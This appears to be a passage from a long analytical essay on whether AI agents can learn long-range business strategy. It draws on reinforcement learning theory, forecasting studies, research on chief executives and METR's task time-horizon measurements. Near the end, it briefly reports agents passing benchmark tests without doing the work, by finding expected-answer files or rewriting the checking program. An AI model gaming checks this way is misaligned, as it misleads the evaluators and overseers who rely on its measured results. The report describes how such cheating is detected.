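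Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's benchmark data that developers typically need 10,000 times as much computing for reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting the model use 100 times as much computing when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind the estimate are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. For learning strategy, however, real outcomes are scarcer than computing, and cheaper computing does not shorten the decade they can take to arrive.

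### Theorems in which the horizon hardly matters

Wang, Du and colleagues proved in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) that, for problems with a finite list of states and actions, the number of episodes needed only has to grow with a power of the logarithm of the horizon *H*. The results so far suggest a steeper increase, and Jiang and Agarwal had conjectured in 2018 that the number must grow at least polynomially with *H*.

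The proof assumes that no reward is negative and that the rewards in an episode never add up to more than 1. The whole reward may arrive at the end, so the theorem covers late results. The algorithm records what happened each time it took a given action in a given state, and later reuses these records to simulate policies it has never tried. One long episode contains many such records, so adding steps to each episode need not greatly increase the number of episodes needed.

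Later work removed the logarithm as well. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) did so at a cost that grows exponentially with the number of states, and *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) brought this down to a polynomial. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, bound the total reward a learner loses over *K* episodes, compared with the best policy, by roughly

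√(*S* · *A* · *K*) + *S*⁸ · *A*³

for *S* states and *A* actions. *H* appears nowhere. After enough episodes, a long chain of connected decisions costs about as much to learn as a series of unconnected ones.

"Enough episodes" can be a very large number, though. For a company so simple that ten states describe it completely and it always chooses among five actions, the second term is 12.5 billion. Since a learner can't lose more than 1 per episode, the guarantee is uninformative until the learner has completed more than 12.5 billion episodes. A learner may do far better than its guarantee, but there is also a lower limit, of order *S* · *A* / *ε*², on the episodes needed to come within *ε* of the best policy. For this company and an *ε* of 0.1, the limit is on the order of 5,000 episodes, or 50,000 years of company history if each episode takes a decade.

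The assumptions also fail for real companies. Nobody can list the states of a market in advance, and competitors deliberately change the rules, which are assumed to stay the same at every step. Zhou and colleagues note that if the rules change from step to step, some dependence on *H* is generally unavoidable.

The theorems refute one version of the argument against AI strategists, that lateness alone makes learning exponentially hard. The shortage of episodes remains, and it is probably the larger problem for strategy.

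### Remedies and what each one needs

Chen and colleagues found that throughout the research they surveyed, developers create signals for the intermediate steps when a single reward at the end becomes uninformative.

The most common way to handle late results is to train a second model, called a critic, to estimate how much reward the agent will get from its current state. An action that leads to a better position than the critic estimated can then get credit before the task ends. Wei and colleagues compared training with and without critics in more than 1,200 runs. Their longest tasks gave an agent up to 64 turns at a computer's command line. With 128 or 512 attempts per update, agents trained with critics scored up to 5.9 percentage points higher than those trained without, but with 2,048 attempts the advantage vanished. One agent trained with a critic used about a quarter of the computing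 to match another trained without one.

A critic thus helps most when attempts are scarce, as they are in strategy. But this critic first had to be trained on 16,000 attempts, and it had access to the tests used to grade the agent's work. The stock market already serves as a rough critic for companies, since prices move within minutes of a takeover announcement. Investors learned to value takeovers from earlier ones, though, and they don't know how the new one will turn out.

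Return redistribution uses finished attempts to assign credit to each step. In RUDDER, a method Zhang describes, a model learns to predict the final reward from the steps taken so far, and each step's credit is the change in that prediction. If a company's predicted chance of success rises from 30% to 55% when it signs a distributor, signing gets a credit of 0.25. The method needs many completed histories that resemble the present case, and it can credit a step that is a symptom of success rather than a cause.

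Zhang gives a small proof that if something missing from the record influences both the action and the result, the record may not even settle whether the action helped or did harm. Suppose executives enter markets only after hearing privately that demand is strong. Their entries will mostly succeed, but a model can't learn from the written record whether entering was wise or the company would have earned more by licensing its product. The reliable remedy is to return to the same state and try the alternative. Nobody can do this with a market, though a programmer can do it with a sandbox, a sealed-off test computer.

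A language model can also review a finished attempt and judge which steps mattered. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, report that this raised success rates by 7.7% on WebShop, a simulated online store, and by 13.8% on ALFWorld, a set of household chores described in text, compared with giving every step equal credit. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole episode with step-by-step comparisons, because the first is crude and the second is noisy. Its method had the highest average success rates of those compared on the same two benchmarks. On both benchmarks, a program can score the attempt as soon as the agent stops, so these gains don't show whether the methods would work when results arrive late.

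Rewarding intermediate steps requires somebody who knows what progress looks like. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) passes credit back to an action only where a chain of checkable evidence connects it to the result. The rule is sensible, but in a market entry it would often leave no credit to pass back. Even in mathematics, where the final answer is easy to check, useful milestones can be hard to define. *What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning* (2024) reports this for the Andrews–Curtis conjecture, an old problem about simplifying algebraic descriptions by a fixed set of moves.

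Many companies reward milestones along the way, such as market share or customer retention. But a learner may pursue the milestones at the expense of the goal, or be penalized for sacrifices that a good strategy needs. Chen and colleagues add that developers may build the same assumptions about progress into both the training signal and the test, in which case the test won't reveal that those assumptions are wrong.

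Simulators and resets address the shortage of episodes directly. Barak and Edelman credited part of the success of the chess program AlphaZero to its ability to return to a position and try another move. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) uses resets in a similar way with language-model agents. Training starts near the end of a successful attempt, then from progressively earlier points. On the combination lock, this would reduce the number of tries from *A^H* to about *A* × *H*. With ten options at each of ten steps, that is about 100 tries instead of 10 billion.

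The method requires an example of success and a way to restart from the middle of it. A real company can't be restarted from its ninth year, so the agent has to practice on a simulated one, which can be restarted thousands of times. The agent then learns to succeed in the simulator. If the simulated rivals are slower to cut their prices than real ones would be, the agent will learn to start price wars, and more practice will reinforce that strategy.

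Hierarchical planning reduces the number of decisions that share a reward. One policy chooses a goal for each stage, and another works out how to reach it. If a 1,000-step task becomes ten stages of 100 steps, the upper policy makes only ten choices and the lower one gets feedback at the end of every stage. Zhang cites an experiment in which an ordinary method with one reward per episode failed to learn effective behavior over several turns, while a hierarchical one succeeded. Companies are already organized this way, but the board still has to wait for the final result to find out whether it chose the right stages. Hierarchy therefore helps with *H* but not with the delay, and it leaves the hardest part of the credit problem to whoever sets the strategy.

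### Whether skill at short tasks carries over to long ones

The remedies are all ways to learn more from long tasks. A stronger reply to Barak and Edelman is that an AI may not need to train on long tasks at all. They partly expected this, since they predicted that developers would train powerful systems on short-term objectives even if the systems later had to act over long periods.

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that a policy generalizes over the horizon if training it to reach nearby goals also makes it better at reaching distant ones. For example, someone who can judge distances between neighboring towns can find a route across a country by linking short trips, and the last leg takes the same skills as the first. This works because the long task consists of short ones, and because the traveler can tell on arrival at each town that it is the right one.

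Reliability transfers in much the same way, as the table of dead ends showed. This may be one reason agents are completing longer tasks, a trend covered in a later section. The transfer applies to mistakes that a short task can expose, such as a bug or a wrong figure in a spreadsheet. But an agent may write every page of a market study without an error and still recommend the wrong market.

Part of strategic judgment probably transfers from short tasks, since much of it consists of the short steps that the former OpenAI researcher described in the LessWrong discussion. Short tasks can't so easily teach how much weight to give each consideration when the result is ten years away. An analyst trained on quarterly results might learn that a competitor's research spending hardly matters, which is true over a quarter but not over a decade. Hilton and colleagues suggest training a system on skills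 with gradually looser feedback. It could move from forecasting a month ahead to a quarter and then a year, but each stage takes longer to score than the one before.

Ord doubts that reinforcement learning transfers widely. DeepMind hoped its game-playing system could apply what it learned in one Atari game to others, but training on one game usually made it worse at learning the next. Another DeepMind agent was superhuman at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe against a child. Ord expects this narrowness to return as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, with models improving more on the tasks they train on than on others.

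Unlike the early game systems, which started from nothing, today's agents start from a model trained on a large part of what people have written. Ord himself calls this first stage of training an enormous boost to generality. It matters for strategy because the training text includes business histories, annual reports, court records and memoirs, which describe decisions whose results are already known. A model can read in a few seconds about a factory that opened decades ago, the reasons its owners gave at the time and what became of it.

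Learning from written histories may be the best answer to the problem of late results, but it has weaknesses. Writers favor famous successes and spectacular failures over ordinary cases. They explain outcomes in hindsight, often with more confidence than the facts justify, and no history records what would have happened if a company had built somewhere else. The lessons may also be out of date. A model that learned retail strategy from the age of department stores would have needed some other way to anticipate online shopping.

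### The same shortage for people

The delay in results does not by itself favor people over AI agents, because people also see few strategic outcomes. An executive who makes one major commitment every three years over a 30-year career makes ten, and may retire before the last results arrive. If each commitment simply succeeds or fails, the outcomes provide at most ten bits of information. Whatever judgment experienced executives have must therefore come mostly from other sources, such as feedback on smaller decisions, advice from colleagues and stories about other companies. The next section examines how good that judgment is.

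AI can draw on more experience than a person can. Barak and Edelman estimated that a worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens a year, so a training collection of a trillion tokens equals 500,000 years of such reading and listening. Copies of one model could also advise a thousand companies at once, and its developer could train a successor on all their results if the companies agreed to share them. The developer would still have to wait for those results, and because the companies used the same model, their mistakes would be less independent than those of a thousand different executives.

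People learn more from each attempt than AI systems do, or at least they used to. Hilton and colleagues roughly estimated that a person needs 50 to 500 hours of play to reach a level in the video game Dota 2 that their training method would reach only after 5 billion interactions, even with an unlimited model size. By that estimate, the person is 100 to 1,000 times as efficient. Their systems learned the game from scratch, while a human player already knows what a map and an enemy are, and the researchers expected the gap to be smaller for models with prior training. Nobody has a comparable estimate for market entries or factories.

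## How good people are at long-range judgment

If people have an advantage in strategy, it should show in how well they predict events years ahead, or in how much better companies do under a good chief executive than under a mediocre one. Researchers have measured both, though rarely over the periods that matter most to strategy.

### Forecasts one to five years ahead

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly regarded analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next. He collected checkable political and economic forecasts from experts, mostly about the next one, three or five years, and waited to see whether they came true. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, summarizes the resulting 2005 book as showing that the experts predicted barely better than "dart-throwing chimps".

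Tetlock thinks people have exaggerated how badly the experts did. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports that the specialists beat random guessing but struggled to do better than experts from other fields. For changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, they also had trouble beating a base rate, meaning a forecast that repeats how often such things usually happen. Everyone's accuracy fell as the forecasts reached further ahead, at a rate that varied by region, period and topic.

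Evidence about longer ranges is scarce. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, found that old long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to score. Even a precise forecast can be impossible to check if nobody still collects reliable figures when it comes due.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also asked small groups of experts, in 1988 and again in 1997, to forecast up to 25 years ahead, and the last of these forecasts came due in 2022. Both groups estimated the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The 1988 group had 13 forecasters, including 4 specialists in nuclear proliferation. The 1997 group had 34, including 11 specialists in proliferation and 9 in border disputes. Forecasters spent about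 a minute on each country.

Tetlock and his co-authors graded each forecast with the Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The base-rate column below gives the score of a forecaster who knows in advance how many of the events will happen but not which ones.

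| Topic and range | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecasting scores get worse over longer periods partly because more happens in 25 years than in five, so comparing forecasters with the base rate is more informative than looking at their raw scores. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third lower than the base rate's over five years but only about an eighth lower over 25, and specialists did no better than non-specialists. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was still only half the base rate's after 25 years. They had given an average probability of 72% to the countries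 that acquired nuclear weapons in that time, compared with 52% from non-specialists.

In 1997, one forecaster wrote that many states could build a nuclear bomb but powerful forces deterred most of them. The forecaster added that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues infer from the pattern of forecasts that this view was common knowledge among proliferation specialists but not among outsiders.

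This is real long-range skill, but the evidence for it is slight. Only three countries changed their nuclear status. The significance test counts 126 combinations of question and period, and Pakistan's 1998 tests alone determine the outcome of five of them. The researchers also chose slow-moving topics to give the forecasters a chance of doing well. A company choosing a country for a factory may face similar questions, but predicting what its rivals will sell in ten years is harder.

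The scores also reflect only one possible course of history. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the risk of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If one had, they would have scored worse than the others.

Later results on expertise are just as mixed. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, ran a forecasting tournament on long-term risks with 169 people. Some were experts on the risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record on all kinds of questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

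General forecasting skill was less useful when the subject was AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Good forecasters often start from how rarely big changes happen, which works well for predicting national borders but badly for predicting a technology that is improving quickly. Many strategic decisions are bets on how such technologies will change.

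### AI models against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems and people on questions whose outcomes are not yet known. Its index converts the Brier score *B* into 100 × (1 − √*B*), so a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always answers 50% gets 50. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset questions" about series such as stock prices and interest rates, and half from "market questions", which are taken from public forecasting sites and more often concern one-off events.

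Superforecasters held a clear lead over AI systems until recently. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the lead at 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress, and projected that it would disappear around November 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions in April 2026, compared with 75.8 for the best AI system.

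The institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that by July several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. When Harford wrote about the benchmark in October, superforecasters scored 68.9 overall and the best specialized AI scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and AI models without special tuning scored just over 61.

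Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single round in mid-2024, in which the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers. The AI systems have since answered different questions, and the institute adjusts statistically for how hard each set was. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to object, but the institute acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

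The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by giving professional forecasters and AI bots the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. The best professionals may still have an edge, since four of the ten finished ahead of every bot.

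A forecaster can match superforecasters without being more accurate than everyone else. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench by August with the market prices they had been given. None reliably beat those prices, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Some AI systems may simply repeat the price. Good Judgment, however, reports that its superforecasters beat the markets on US interest rates. In September 2025, they were certain of a cut while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s percent, and the cut came. One such forecast improves the Brier score by less than 0.01, so establishing an edge would take many of them.

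For strategy, the main weakness of all these results is that the forecasts are so short. ForecastBench includes questions about periods from a week to ten years, but those that have resolved are mostly the short ones. The Cassi system featured in the July announcement dates from May 10, 2026, so its score in that announcement could only cover questions that resolved within about 12 weeks. Nobody has compared today's AI with people on forecasts five years ahead, and no such comparison can be finished before 2031.

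The questions also differ from those an executive asks, such as what will happen if the company enters a market compared with what will happen if it stays out. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Specialists he spoke to thought AI still trailed top superforecasters on these questions but would improve gradually.

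Alexander adds that a correct conditional forecast can still mislead if the decision and the result share a cause, such as strong demand. To separate causation from correlation, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. People's ability to make causal forecasts about real companies is no better documented than AI's.

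### How much a company depends on its chief executive

Executives may be poor forecasters and still run companies well. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) tried to isolate executives' influence by following top managers from one company to another. If two companies both borrow more than expected while the same manager is there, the manager is probably the reason. They measured this influence with a "manager fixed effect", a number for each manager that captures what stays the same across employers.

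In *Managing With Style*, Bertrand and Schoar found that differences between individual managers accounted for a significant part of the differences in how companies invest, finance themselves and organize their work. Managers with an MBA followed more aggressive strategies on average, and managers from older generations were more conservative. They also found that managers whose companies performed better earned more and tended to work at better governed companies.

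A manager's style is easier to detect than their skill. A board that has already decided to expand will look for an executive known for expanding, who then gets credit for a strategy the company would have followed anyway.

Luck is another problem. Suppose a company's profit varies purely at random over 20 years, and five chief executives serve four years each without affecting it. Their average profits will still differ. With *k* executives over *n* years, these differences account on average for (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1) of the variation in profit. In this example, that is 4/19, or 21%.

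In *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* (2014), Markus Fitza concluded that chance could explain much of the influence that earlier studies had credited to chief executives. Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that the effect is much larger than chance when researchers use a better statistical method. The disagreement shows how hard it is to recognize good strategic judgment even with decades of data on many companies, and a board that has watched one executive for five years has far less data.

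In *Do CEOs Matter? Evidence from Hospitalization Events* (2020), Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon avoided the hiring problem by studying Danish companies while their chief executives were in the hospital. Boards don't choose when an executive falls ill, so a drop in profit during the absence is better evidence that the executive matters. Profitability did fall, and the absence of other senior managers had no similar effect.

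This is probably the best evidence that chief executives make a difference, but it concerns short-term work rather than long-range strategy. When a chief executive is away for a few weeks, the company still has its ten-year strategy but lacks someone to approve spending, settle arguments and keep a nervous customer from leaving. That work affects the same year's accounts. The study also compares having a chief executive with temporarily lacking one, so it provides little evidence of how much a better strategist would add.

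### The Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman instead asked how intelligent leaders are. They used scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests, which nearly all men of the relevant generations took at 18. The scores run from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Occupation | Cognitive score, in standard deviations above average | Annual earnings, in thousands of kronor |
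|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Chief executives of the largest companies earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower. Barak and Edelman infer that the ability to process information matters less in jobs with longer horizons. If that ability were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average. Since AI's main advantage is in processing information, AI should gain less in those jobs.

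The comparison with doctors is weak because medical schools select students largely on academic results, so a high average among doctors is little evidence of how much intelligence the work needs. The averages also can't show whether more intelligent executives do better than others in the same job.

We should expect a top-0.1% score only if boards select on intelligence alone. Suppose they instead choose people three standard deviations above average on a mix of qualities. If intelligence has a correlation of *r* with that mix, and all the scores are normally distributed, the chosen executives will average 3*r* standard deviations above the mean on the intelligence test. A score of 0.85 then implies a correlation of about 0.28, so intelligence would account for only about 8% of the variation in what boards look for. That supports Barak and Edelman, but more intelligence would still help.

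*Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, examined the same tests for 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. A psychologist had interviewed each conscript and rated his willingness to take responsibility, independence, persistence, emotional stability and initiative. The resulting "noncognitive" score predicted who became a chief executive better than the intelligence score did, and it was also the score on which chief executives differed most from people in other highly skilled professions.

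The median chief executive of a large company (in this study, one with at least 10 billion kronor in assets) was in the top 17% for intelligence and the top 5% for a combination of intelligence, noncognitive ability and height. So boards seem to choose people who are unusual, but for several qualities at once.

These results support part of the 2022 inference. But the traits have a nearly straight-line relationship with both executives' pay and company size. If the traits mattered less and less at higher levels, the lines should flatten. Pay and company size aren't the same as good strategy, though, and Adams and colleagues found that the traits explained even less of the differences in companies' policies and performance than of those in executives' careers.

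The tests don't measure most of what makes a chief executive. The three traits account for only about a tenth of the extra pay that executives of large companies receive. For every large-company chief executive, there were more than 100 men in corporate management who had a better combination of traits than the median chief executive of such a company but never got such a job during the seven years. They may have lacked some unmeasured ability, the right contacts, or luck. Founders scored slightly lower than hired executives outside family firms, although many founders had built successful companies.

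Barak and Edelman anticipated the objection that companies might be hiring the wrong people. They thought it implausible because executives are so expensive that companies would have found out by now if cleverer ones were worth more. But this assumes boards can tell which executives made good decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's point that people disagree about those decisions. If boards can't tell, they could overlook the best strategists for decades and still pay the executives they hire very well.

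The scores also cover only differences among people. Large-company executives and doctors differ by a third of a standard deviation, while an AI can read more company records in a day than an executive could in a lifetime. Evidence that a slightly higher score adds little to a person's career is a poor guide to the value of such a large difference in reading capacity.

### Where a human advantage could lie

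The evidence supports almost no human advantage over the best AI systems in predicting events up to a few months ahead. People might do better over several years or on conditional questions, but the long-range evidence compares specialists only with other people. In the nuclear study, the specialists' lead after 25 years was 0.03 Brier points, on one of the two topics.

That lead came from knowing particular governments and what restrained them, so knowledge of people and institutions is more likely to be a lasting advantage. An AI can learn some of this from what specialists write. It would have more trouble learning what a minister says in private, or that a supplier's two owners have stopped speaking to each other. But an executive who hears such things can tell an AI adviser, so people's better access to information may not give them a lasting advantage in judgment.

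Good Judgment, a forecasting company, also thinks people are better than AI at deciding which questions to ask. In its own trials, AI systems wrote ambiguous questions, relied on data that didn't exist and missed the political context that would have made the answers useful. These are the company's observations, not results from a controlled comparison. Forecasting scores don't measure this part of strategy. For example, a board could have an accurate forecast of next year's sales but never ask whether its product will become obsolete.

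The third possibility is being trusted, which fits the management studies best. Swedish chief executives stand out most for qualities that make other people willing to follow them, and the Danish companies did worse without their chief executive even though their other senior managers were still working. Harford adds that making a forecast together can be more useful than the number it produces, because experts and decision makers have to think the problem through. He also finds it unsettling that some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems that may soon make the forecasts.

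None of these studies measured trust directly or included an AI chief executive for comparison. An advantage based on trust would depend on what employees, lenders and customers are willing to accept. It could keep people in charge of companies even if AI chose better strategies, but it could shrink as people get used to dealing with AI.

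## How long a task AI agents can finish

In early 2023, the best AI model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about four minutes, with a success rate of roughly half. By November 2026, the best models had the same success rate on tasks that take a working week. If that trend continues, agents will be completing tasks that take a person a year in 2028. That would not necessarily mean they could plan for a company years ahead, because the trend measures hours of human work, and a strategic decision may take very few hours.

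### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years of experience on average, and METR asks them to finish as fast as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours long, because four is the square root of 2 × 8.

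The people METR uses to time its tasks know little or nothing about the project beforehand, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who already knew the code might need less time.

An agent then attempts every task six times, with much the same instructions and tools, and a program scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's successes and failures. The curve predicts the probability of success from the logarithm of the task's length *t*:

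*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) gives the time horizon for any other success rate *p* as

*t_p* = *h* · (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

Suppose an agent has these results:

| Length of task | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 75% | 3 to 1 |
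| 4 hours | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 16 hours | 25% | 1 to 3 |

The odds of success fall by a factor of three each time task length quadruples, so *β* is ln 3 / ln 4, or about 0.79. The 50% time horizon is four hours. The formula puts the 80% horizon at 4 × (1/4)^(1/0.79) hours, or about 42 minutes, which is about a sixth as long.

Real results don't fall exactly on a curve, so METR finds the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It estimates the uncertainty by repeating the calculation on many random samples of the tasks and attempts.

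An agent with a 50% success rate at a given task length can also solve some tasks of that length every time and others never. METR measured a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length is evidently only part of what makes a task hard for an agent.

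### From four minutes to a working week

METR introduced the time-horizon measure in March 2025. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and progress might have sped up in 2024.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days.

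| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

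The first five rows come from the January revision, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached about half of the predicted 24 hours in February, and in March she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

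METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on November 20, 2026 and focuses on abilities that matter for AI research. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is close to the top of Cotra's January range and well short of her March guess.

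The new collection includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also includes more open-ended tasks. The models still did worse than people on the open-ended tasks that call for judgment, as the next section describes.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

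The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because there were too few long tasks. The January collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them, relying on estimates for the rest. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks above eight hours at least some of the time, so few failures remained to show where its limit lay. In May, METR warned that the collection could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

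Even the timed tasks have uncertain lengths. METR's calculation treats each human time as exact, although it may come from very few attempts and leaves out the people who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

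The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every task look twice as long as it is doubles all the horizons but does not change their growth rate. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. This would make the long tasks look shorter than they are, so the true horizon would be growing faster than the published one.

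The choice of tasks matters more. When METR changed its set of tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 and one GPT-4 version's horizon fell by more than half, although the models had not changed. METR acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks and that the new ones probably covered a slightly different range of difficulty.

Some doublings of task length are harder for AI than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take a person half an hour were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

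This means part of the progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was easier than it looks in the table. It doesn't explain the more recent pace, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the flat stretch. From there to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew more than fivefold in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months.

*How to game the METR plot* disputes the trend itself. The 2025 estimates for the best models relied on just 14 tasks of one to four hours, and developers were actively trying to improve at that kind of task. The essay also argues that assuming a logistic curve almost automatically produces a steady doubling. Under that assumption, equal gains in the log-odds of success do multiply task length by equal factors. But developers still have to achieve those gains year after year, and the choice of curve can't turn an agent limited to four-minute tasks into one that solves day-long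 tasks.

Agents can also pass a test without doing the work, for example by finding a file with the expected answers or rewriting the program that checks their output. METR searches for such cases automatically, and several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. In January it also removed or changed some tasks that were easy to cheat on. Cheating that reviewers miss still counts as success, and with so few long tasks, a handful of missed cases could noticeably raise an agent's measured horizon.

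Work that passes a test without cheating may still not be good enough to use. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers of real software projects would have rejected roughly half of the changes by recent agents that passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Maintainers care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project, which the tests don't measure. METR also found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks. The length of task that agents can finish has still grown from minutes to days, but that growth shows progress on well-specified work.

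### Why a small gain in accuracy goes a long way

Toby Ord, whose limit on learning from pass-or-fail results appeared earlier, proposed a simple model of these success rates in 2025. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of human working time. The chance of success then halves with every additional *h* of length:

*P*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

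Under this model, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed on half of 40-hour tasks, a quarter of 80-hour tasks and about 6% of 160-hour tasks. The model can also be used to estimate how long a task the agent could finish at a higher success rate than 50%.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Length for an agent with a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 32% | 13 hours |
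| 90% | 15% | 6 hours |
| 99% | 1.4% | 35 minutes |

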